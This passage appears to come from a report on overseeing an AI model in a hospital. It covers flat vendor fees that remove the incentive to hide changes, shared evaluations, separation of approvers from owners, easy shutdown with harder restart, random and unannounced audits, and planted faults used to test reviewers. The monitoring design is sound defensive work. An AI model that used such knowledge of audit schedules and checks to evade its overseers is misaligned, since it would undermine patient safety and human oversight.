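Charging the vendor for reviews seems fair because the vendor makes most of the changes. The charge should be a flat yearly fee, because a vendor that pays $20,000 for each change it announces and nothing for the ones it hides has a reason to hide them. A contractual penalty for undisclosed changes that the hospital discovers would further discourage hiding them. People who report incidents should never pay for the review that follows.

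Customers can save money by sharing the general tests. If 40 hospitals each commissioned the same $200,000 evaluation of a new model, they would spend $8 million in total, but each would pay only $5,000 if they shared one. Each hospital would still need a smaller test on its own patients, since the same sepsis model needed very different alert settings at different hospitals.

The department that benefits from a system should not have the final say on whether to keep it. When a use could have serious consequences, Srivastava requires the person who approves the system to be separate from both its business owner and its evaluators. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, reviewers should have enough expertise to criticize a model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get it changed. Independent reviewers also need relevant knowledge. Charnock and colleagues note METR's report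 that some of the weaknesses it found at Anthropic would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

Stopping a system should require less authority than restarting it. Any senior nurse on duty should be able to switch off the assistant, because a few hours without it would do little harm, but only the committee should be able to switch it back on after a serious incident. If the committee and the department disagree about a serious risk, the hospital's board should decide.

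### Keeping reviews from becoming routine

The committee can record what each review changed, such as a new limit, a repaired filter or a withdrawn feature. If six reviews in a row change nothing, the committee should find out why before it schedules fewer. If the reviewers can still find a fault planted to test them, the system is probably stable and the committee can lengthen the interval between reviews.

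Counting the changes that reviews produce can also distort the reviews. A committee that has to show results may reword a notice every year, as research boards often edited the consent form in response to reports of harm. The record should state which risk each change was meant to reduce, and the next review should check whether the change reduced it.

Random audits cover areas where nobody expects a problem. Srivastava sets aside part of the monitoring budget for them and has staff choose the targets regardless of risk tier. Otherwise, an organization would look only where it already saw danger, and the lack of findings elsewhere would seem to confirm that those areas were safe. The hospital might normally check the assistant's medical drafts but pick one week a year to read a sample of its replies about appointments.

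Unannounced reviews are harder to prepare for. At an AI company, an unannounced visit can be burdensome because outsiders need vetting and supervised access, and staff may have to interrupt a training run. The hospital can get much of the benefit with little effort by drawing messages from a random past week, which nobody can now change.

Incidents should also change the next review. Under R-BED, an organization can't record that it has learned from a failure until it has changed at least one part of its evaluation. After the incident in month 9, the hospital would add painkiller brand names to the assistant's permanent test set, so that every later version is tested on the question that led to a patient's hospitalization.
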